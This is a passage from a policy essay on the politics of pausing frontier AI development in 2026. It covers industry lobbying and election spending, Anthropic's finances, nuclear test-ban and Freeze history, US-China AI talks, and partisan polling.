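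The companies are increasingly borrowing to pay for this, which gives bondholders a stake in the boom as well. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

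Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up 30.8 per cent of the S&P 500 index of large American companies on 2 November, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Their share was almost as high two years earlier. This share is a rough measure of dependence on AI, because it counts all of Apple and leaves out Broadcom, which makes AI chips. AI's effect on the index's growth is clearer. Bug.hr's *Četiri diva AI-ja ostvarilo polovicu rasta američke burze* (2025) attributes about half of the index's gain in 2025, up to 24 November, to Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft.

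### Cheap lobbying

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, less than the $7.5 million in the headline, which came from a watchdog group. No total is exact because the companies use different accounting methods. Three years earlier, Anthropic had reported spending at least $50,000 in a quarter.

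These sums are tiny for the industry. Amazon's capital investment averaged about $34 million an hour in the same quarter. Either the companies get the access they want cheaply, or they have not yet felt threatened enough to spend more.

Some of the lobbying could even make a pause easier. OpenAI asked for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. An agreement to slow down would go further than sharing information, but antitrust law is an obstacle to both.

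### Election money

The industry spent far more on the elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money. Rim Country Gazette's *AI Companies Dump $265 Million Into Midterms to promote Data Centers* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's count of about $265 million in pledges from AI companies. They followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. The following year, Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted.

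The two main AI networks fought each other. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) links Leading the Future to OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and the rival network, Public First, to Anthropic. OpenAI wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic supported stricter rules, including state laws. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

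| Group | Wanted | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Candidates who oppose the industry's agenda | More than $1.3 million | Both candidates it opposed lost, and the one it supported won |

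NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* is the source for the two large networks' figures, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* is the source for Guardrails Alliance's. The success rates do not show whose spending was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

Its clearest win was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million opposing him, while groups that favoured regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). The winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Brockman later dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, NDTV Profit reported.

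Leading the Future's clearest defeat came in November, when Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Its Republican arm and a closely linked group had spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent ran on protecting children online, and both networks largely stayed out of general elections (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). An analysis by The Intercept found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

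This suggests that the money helped most in races few people were watching, and that by November the industry's support had become a liability. But the industry needs much less from Congress than its critics do. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can stop it. Neither large network was campaigning for a pause.

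### Companies valued on their next models

A pause would hurt Anthropic much more than the test ban hurt any weapons maker. Anthropic went public in November, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Its annualized revenue in October was $81 billion, so investors paid more than 18 times annual revenue, mostly for future growth.

That growth depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that free open models were only about four months behind the best paid ones. If Anthropic alone stopped training new models, customers could soon find something as good for less. If every developer stopped, including makers of open models, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and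 Anthropic would save the cost of training. It would probably keep much of its revenue, but not the growth that investors had paid for.

Anthropic would also still have to pay its bills during a pause. It has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers however its business does, and BOL News puts its long-term commitments at nearly $900 billion. Those sums equal about five and eleven years of revenue, respectively, at October's rate of sales. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default, because many of these costs are fixed while customers pay according to use. Anthropic could use computers reserved for training to serve customers instead, but only if demand kept rising.

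Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus for investors, that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that its core plan is to have AI improve its own successors. Pause campaigners want to stop this use of AI.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would lose less from a pause because they have large businesses that existed before chatbots, and a pause would cut the spending that has worried their shareholders. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent after its third-quarter results, partly because search was slowing. Chipmakers and indebted companies that rent out computing power lack that protection.

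### Savers as an interest group

Two days after the midterms, technology shares had their biggest one-day fall in more than six years, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victories would slow data centre construction. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion that day, though higher interest rates had already made investors nervous. A national pause on AI training would probably frighten investors more.

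About 60 per cent of Americans own shares, many through pension accounts. The median family with retirement savings had $87,000 in them in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. If 60 per cent of those savings followed the S&P 500, about $16,000 would be in the six largest technology companies, and the family would lose $8,000 if their value halved. That is more than most people would lose by giving up a chatbot. But it does not make savers an organised group, because they face the same problem as the people in Olson's theory who could each save $10. The richest tenth of households, who own nearly 90 per cent of shares, are much better placed to organise.

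Share prices can influence a government without anyone organising. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, when shares and government bonds had fallen sharply. A president who expected an AI pause to cause a crash would hesitate for the same reason, even if most voters wanted it. Governments had no similar reason to hesitate over limiting nuclear weapons, because few people's savings depended on warhead production.

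### Interests on the other side

Wilson expected a more even fight when one small group stands to gain and another to lose, since both sides then organise. AI has more organised critics than nuclear weapons had, though few of them want a pause. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* describes how Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union allied against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen over the California AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

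Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI in scripts, but the contract does not limit what AI companies build. Authors and publishers sued Anthropic for copying pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Such claims make AI more expensive, but they can also give creators a reason to want the companies to do well. For example, OpenAI's 2024 deal to use News Corp's journalism was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

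Insurers could do more to slow AI, because they have to price its risks. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Nuclear power faced a similar problem when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total. A government that wanted AI development to continue could do the same.

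Nearby residents have cost the industry more than unions, artists or insurers have. The Korea Times reported that UBS estimated construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. But many residents would accept much less than a pause.

AI companies that favour some rules fund allies who lack money. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's non-profit arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. Nuclear contractors never financed campaigns for tighter control of their own products on this scale. A pause campaign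 can use the laws this money helps to pass, but it would probably lose the donors if it tried to stop their main business.

### A difference of size or of kind?

The AI industry is much bigger than the nuclear weapons business was. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons and related programmes from 1940 to 1996. That averages roughly $200 billion a year in today's money. Four AI companies will spend more than three times that amount in 2026.

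The AI industry can be beaten despite its size. It lost some expensive election races in 2026, and its members disagree openly about regulation. But it differs from the nuclear weapons industry, whose members a government could pay to accept limits because it was already their customer. Kennedy could offer the laboratories underground tests, and Carter could buy cruise missiles. No government could replace the $740 billion a year of private investment in AI, which is nearly as much as the whole US military budget.

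A government could still reduce the losses by buying computing power for safety research, letting companies keep selling their existing models, or limiting the growth of new training runs before companies sign contracts for more chips. The last option gets more expensive the longer a government waits. If Bank of America's forecast is right, a pause won at the end of 2027 would come after the industry had invested another trillion dollars, much of it borrowed.

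## The argument that a rival will not stop

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump gave two reasons to keep AI regulation light. He told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for all AI.

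The argument that a rival will not stop is much older than the AI industry. American officials used it to justify building the hydrogen bomb, continuing nuclear tests and rejecting the Freeze.

1. The rival will continue whatever we do.
2. Falling behind the rival would be disastrous.
3. If the rival promised to stop, we could not check that it had.
4. So stopping would be reckless.

If the rival will continue and falling behind would be disastrous, that rules out stopping alone. Ruling out a mutual halt also requires showing that nobody could check whether each side had stopped. Opponents of AI pause campaigns often argue only against stopping alone, although PauseAI and Stop the AI Race ask for a halt that binds everyone.

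### The prisoner's dilemma

The reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both get longer sentences than if they had kept quiet. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, sees a similar pattern between the United States and China, and between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

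The table shows one country's payoffs in such a race, using invented numbers where higher is better. The rival faces the same choice and payoffs.

| We | The rival | If racing is safe | If any race endangers everyone | If each racer adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pauses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Pauses | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | Races | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Race | Races | 1 | −2 | −5 |

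If racing is safe, we do better by racing whatever the rival does. We get 5 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if it races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping.

The last two columns subtract an amount for the chance that the race kills everyone, including the winner. Suppose one racer is enough to create the whole danger, which lowers each side's payoff by 3. Then our best choice is to copy the rival. Kluth calls this game Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. A conditional demand fits this game best, because each side wants to stop once it is sure the other has.

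Now suppose that each racer lowers everyone's payoff by 3, so that two lower it by 6. A country then does better by pausing, whether or not its rival pauses. If each racer lowered payoffs by between 1 and 2, the game would be Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Kluth thinks Chicken describes the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because the players can lose control.

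Two officials could therefore agree about China and still disagree about a pause if one thinks AI will never escape human control and the other, like Evan Hubinger, thinks it could well kill everyone.

Kluth also points out that players in a repeated game can settle into cooperation. Each can punish cheating in the next round, provided it can detect the cheating and there is a next round. "Whoever wins SI wins" implies that there won't be one. Nobody knows whether the AI race will end with a permanent winner, but the nuclear arms race did not. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and could not turn that monopoly into lasting control.

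### The Soviet Union as the rival

Americans had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to keep going, and Truman was probably right about that in 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead anyway.

It is less clear that falling behind would have been disastrous. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and then caught up, protected in the meantime by its large stock of atomic bombs. Americans also misjudged who was ahead. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, but by September 1961 American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated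 that it had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The American, Soviet and British governments separately announced the nuclear testing moratorium that began in November 1958, while their negotiators were meeting in Geneva. No inspectors checked compliance. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

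In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists privately that they would test again that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and set off the first explosion two days later. More than 50 followed in about two months, including the largest in history, at around 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September and in the atmosphere the following April.

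People who already distrusted the Soviet Union took its return to testing as proof that it would not stop, since its scientists had prepared in secret while its diplomats negotiated. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But the halt had lasted 34 months, everyone knew when it ended, and the United States was testing again two weeks later. Soviet scientists learned a good deal from their tests but did not overtake the Americans.

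Seventeen months after that speech, Kennedy's government signed a treaty that had no inspectors either. Kennedy had no more reason to trust Khrushchev than before, but the treaty covered only explosions that American instruments could detect, and any party could withdraw on three months' notice.

Later, the United States was the rival that would not stop. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited Reagan to join him. Reagan refused, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing until February 1987. The pause did little harm to Soviet security, because the country already had tens of thousands of warheads.

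### What a mutual demand and seismographs could answer

The Freeze would start only if the Soviet Union also stopped building, so its supporters did not have to claim that the Soviet Union would stop. If it refused, the United States would have lost nothing by offering. Reagan therefore argued about the balance of forces. In March 1982 he said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would have made permanent. Many former officials disputed this, and Forsberg had based her proposal on the two arsenals being roughly equal.

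Whether anyone could check that a rival had stopped testing was partly a question for seismologists, and the government's answers were not always reliable. In September 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission carried out its first fully contained underground test, called Rainier, in Nevada. It later announced that instruments had detected the explosion no more than about 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone asked government seismologists, who told him that a station in Alaska, more than 2,000 miles from the site, had recorded it. The commission, which ran the tests, corrected its statement. The error had favoured continued testing by making a ban seem harder to verify.

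In 1986, during Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had been arguing about monitoring on Soviet soil for nearly 30 years. Seismometers could detect tests but not warhead production, so they answered the objection to a test ban much better than the objection to the Freeze.

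### Accusations of disloyalty

If a rival will not stop, anyone who asks for restraint seems to be helping it, and some politicians concluded that anti-nuclear campaigners were doing so on purpose. In May 1960, days before SANE's rally at Madison Square Garden, Senator Thomas Dodd's internal security subcommittee asked Henry Abrams, the rally's organiser, whether he was a Communist. Abrams refused to answer, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Norman Cousins removed him. After the rally, Dodd told the Senate that Communists had infiltrated SANE and called on it to purge them.

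SANE's board voted to bar Communists and told local chapters to adopt the rule. Many chapters around New York refused and left. The purge probably hurt SANE more than Dodd's hearings did, because the group lost some of its most active members shortly before the moratorium ended.

Women Strike for Peace did not screen its members. When the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned some of them in December 1962, Dagmar Wilson, the group's best-known founder, testified that she did not want to control who joined. Supporters filled the room, applauded the witnesses and gave them flowers. A Washington Post cartoon showed a latecomer asking whether it was women or peace that was un-American.

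Reagan made the same kind of accusation against the Freeze. In October 1982 he told veterans in Ohio that the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating sincere people. When reporters asked for evidence, he cited articles in *Reader's Digest*, among other sources. An FBI report released the following March found that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. The Soviet government liked the idea of a freeze, and so did most Americans. A proposal that a rival likes may still benefit both sides, as any successful treaty must.

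### The case against pausing because of China

Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said in November that the United States was "obviously" ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". He described Chinese models as dangerous sources of cyberattacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier, Frudd reported.

The Free Beacon points out that five states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American power more than the treaty with limiting their spread, because allies under American protection did not need a bomb. It also reports that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model to attack Taiwanese government websites, and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools when attacks are so common.

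The nuclear part of this argument is weaker than it looks. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left, but in 1963 Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The treaty was also meant to keep weapons from new countries, whereas a frontier AI pause would be a bargain between the two leaders, more like the test ban. The cybersecurity point is stronger against a ban on AI tools than against a pause on new ones, since a pause would let defenders keep the tools they have. But attackers could go on finding new uses for existing models, and a country that had paused might lack the better model it needed to keep up.

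Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who wrote nuclear war plans, makes a more careful case in Townhall. "Do not demand that America freeze frontier development while China scales," he writes. He calls unverifiable arms control "theater" and notes that models can be copied and that "AI has no plutonium". But he would accept licences for models above a set level of capability and agreed limits on things inspectors can observe, including computing power. A campaigner for a verified mutual pause could agree with much of this.

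American officials also weaken their own case when they boast about their lead over China. Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot", and Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The bigger the lead, the longer the United States could stop without losing it. The lead in models seems to be a matter of months, so the United States could probably stop alone for a few weeks and keep it, but not for a year.

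### China's position

The Chinese government has not said that it would join a pause. Kluth thinks that a country slightly behind believes it cannot slow down without losing. The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze in 1964 for the same reason.

Some of China's leading AI advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, days after Amodei and Altman published new calls for caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts opposed OpenAI's and Anthropic's call to slow AI") reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked AI strategy institute, did not want powerful people with interests at stake to set the pace. He preferred safety standards and mandatory incident reports, as in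 civil aviation.

But Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said that AI had already begun to improve itself. The advisers favoured working with the United States on safety. Their position leaves room for banning particular kinds of system but very little for a general freeze.

Xi wants wider access to AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him saying in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer ones develop theirs. Wider access would make a freeze harder to enforce, because more developers could build on each published model.

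### The dialogue announced in September

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though not about slowing it. They held their first round of talks in the United States in September 2026, alongside trade talks. Chinese state media described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government used the same terms in its text, but with "AI" in place of "Super Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

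The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

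On 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement included the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

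United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins") reported that the next round was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, when Trump and Xi were days from their fourth meeting of the year (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

The closest nuclear parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, about five weeks before their negotiators completed the test ban treaty. A hotline is easier to agree on than a ban because neither side gives anything up. The test ban followed five years of negotiations about testing itself. None of the topics Bessent listed would slow either country down, so the dialogue has not yet shown whether China would accept a mutual limit.

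### Polls on beating China

Most American voters seem to put safety ahead of winning when pollsters make them choose. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules that make AI safe and protect data, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. The question did not mention China. Yet 79 per cent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

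*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if they meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Because the question said "potentially", respondents could assume that the US would not lose its lead. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, most voters supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress.

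Americans still rate competing with China below controlling AI when they are asked about each goal separately. The Los Angeles Times reports that slightly under half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll rated competing with China as highly important, far fewer than said the same of keeping AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 26 per cent among those under 30 and 56 per cent among those 65 and over.

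In the same survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. Most published measures of the leading models put the United States ahead, but a politician could still campaign on an AI gap, as Kennedy did on a missile gap.

These polls asked people to choose between winning the AI race and having rules, which are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. Support for a pause that China refused to join would probably be lower, just as support for the Freeze fell when pollsters mentioned the possibility of Soviet cheating.

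### Several companies in two countries

During the Cold War, two governments controlled nearly all nuclear weapons, whereas several companies in each of two countries develop frontier AI. The American companies each say that the others will continue and that it would be dangerous if a less careful one won, and none can see what the others are training. Anthropic reasoned this way in February, when it said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

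The companies' problem is easier to solve than the superpowers' was. Congress could order all the American companies to stop on the same day, send inspectors and punish anyone who cheated, whereas no authority stood above the United States and the Soviet Union. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for government help with pacing frontier AI development. Trump answers that China would gain, which shifts the problem from rivalry between companies to rivalry between states.

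After 1972 the superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run it. As Maness says, this makes it harder to check that a country has given up a dangerous model. It also makes racing a less reliable way to stay ahead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, which still needed four years, reactors and tons of uranium to build a copy. A thief who took the files of an American model could use it within days, so a country that races without securing its laboratories may end up supplying its rival.

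## Party loyalties

The argument about China comes mainly from a Republican president, so a voter's opinion of an AI pause could come to depend on their opinion of him. The Freeze had this problem in 1984, after the Democrats adopted its proposal, which had earlier won in districts that voted for Reagan.

### Partisan coding

An issue is partisan-coded when voters read a position on it as a sign of party. People who hear that a stranger wants stricter gun laws, for example, will usually guess that the stranger votes Democratic. A difference in party support alone does not have that effect. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. At those rates, 130 people in a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans would hold that view,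 and anyone who assumed they were all Democrats would be wrong about 54 of them.

Once a proposal is associated with a party, people judge it by who supports it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Party over Policy* (2003) by showing liberal and conservative students a welfare proposal that was either generous or strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party in Congress backed the proposal, they mostly followed their own party, whatever the proposal contained, and denied that the label had influenced them. A campaign that loses supporters this way will have trouble winning them back with a better argument about verification.

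### From the test ban to Mondale

The test ban never became a party issue. In September 1963, 55 Democratic and 25 Republican senators voted for the treaty, and 11 Democrats and 8 Republicans voted against it. Approval required 66 votes, two-thirds of the senators voting, so Kennedy could not have won with Democrats alone. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, supported him. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, voted against the treaty, and Lyndon Johnson's campaign attacked him for it with a television advertisement about a girl eating ice cream and the strontium-90 in children's food. But the campaign could hardly blame Goldwater's party, since three-quarters of Republican senators had voted for the treaty.

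The Freeze also started with support from both parties. After the early wins in western Massachusetts, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. By May 1983, when the House passed its version, the parties had already moved apart. About 84 per cent of the Democrats who voted supported it, compared with 36 per cent of the Republicans.

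The presidential campaign widened the gap. The Nation reports that every major candidate in the 1984 Democratic primaries endorsed a freeze, including Walter Mondale, who won the nomination and then lost 49 states to Reagan. His defeat looked like a rejection of the Freeze. Randy Kehler, who had first put the proposal on a ballot, came to regret allying with politicians who, in his view, had joined only to express their dissatisfaction with Reagan.

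The election was a poor test of opinion on the Freeze. Reagan won 59 per cent of the vote, while polls had found at least 70 per cent support for a mutual freeze. If voters matched those polls, at least 29 per cent of them, or about half of Reagan's voters, supported a freeze and still voted for him. This estimate is rough because the polls covered all adults and came from different months. But it suggests that many people liked the Freeze and cared more about something else, most likely the economy.

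Whether the alliance with the Democrats hurt the Freeze depends on what else the campaign could have done. Only a president could negotiate a freeze, and Reagan opposed one, so a campaign that wanted results soon had to back someone who might replace him. The House resolution would have failed without the Democratic majority. The alliance may even have helped for a while. Reagan changed his tone in January 1984, when he could expect to face an opponent who supported the Freeze, although Beth Fischer traces the change to other causes. After the November election, he no longer faced that opponent.

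The campaign therefore probably had to become identified with one party to reach national politics, and its mistake was to have so little left when that party lost. Britain's Labour Party had a similar experience with a more radical policy. It campaigned in the 1983 and 1987 elections on giving up British nuclear weapons unilaterally, lost both, and dropped the policy in 1989.

The partisan divide over the nuclear freeze did not extend to arms control in general. In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and four of the five opponents were Republicans. Republican senators who distrusted a freeze proposed by Democrats could accept a treaty signed by Reagan.

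### Polls on AI by party

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in Pew surveys between 2023 and 2025, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. These opposing shifts were not visible in national averages. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the same overall figure, 52 per cent, for 2023 and 2026, but over that period concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

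Views of the government changed even more. In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI well, but by February 2026 Democrats were more likely to doubt it, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trump had replaced Biden in between, so many people were probably judging the president. The same surveys found a new gap between the parties in confidence in AI companies. The change of president makes this harder to explain, though the companies' leaders had become visibly closer to Trump.

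The Axios Harris poll, which asks Americans about companies' reputations, found a similar change. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them by 2026. That wording seems too strong, because 35 per cent of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

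The parties differ least on whether the government should act. A mid-2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, reported in Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that majorities of both parties favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. They differ more on how serious the danger is, judging by YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap between the parties on local data centres falls in between. In a survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), majorities of both parties opposed them, but the Democratic majority was much larger.

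| Position | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46 | 59 | Anderson and Bishop |
| | June 2025 | 51 | 50 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54 | 70 | Pew Research Center |
| | February 2026 | 74 | 61 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | Pew Research Center |
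| | February 2026 | 65 | 53 | Pew Research Center |
| Government should review advanced models before release | Mid-2026 | 76 | 64 | Miami Herald |
| Opposed to a data centre in their community | August 2026 | 76 | 52 | Talking Points Memo |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | September 2026 | 53 | 29 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76 | 54 | Labow |

The best evidence on a pause itself is the Data for Progress poll, in which Republican support for the Sanders and Casar bill was only five points below overall support. That is a small gap for a bill by two of the most left-wing members of Congress, but the pollsters did not name the sponsors. Cohen's experiment suggests that naming them would have widened the gap.

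CBS News reported that in another survey, from the same week as YouGov's, views on AI did not closely follow age or partisanship. The survey also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were gloomier about it in other ways. The two surveys are compatible if Republicans and Democrats worry about the same things but Democrats worry more.

A treaty could divide the parties more than a national law would. Anderson and Bishop report that in a 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Republicans might also distrust an international agency that approved training runs, which PauseAI proposes.

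### Politicians who agree on less than a pause

The clearest show of agreement in Congress came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause from Trump's tax and spending bill. The clause would have penalised states that regulated AI over the next ten years. In May, the House had passed the bill, including a version of the clause, by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. Seventeen Republican governors objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect musicians and children, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main sponsor, and then abandoned it. Cruz also voted to remove the clause.

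The vote shows that a measure helping AI companies can lose badly in both parties. But the count exaggerates the agreement, because some senators, like Cruz, abandoned the clause once it was already beaten. The 99 senators also agreed only that states should be free to regulate. Some wanted strict AI laws, and others only objected to Washington overruling the states.

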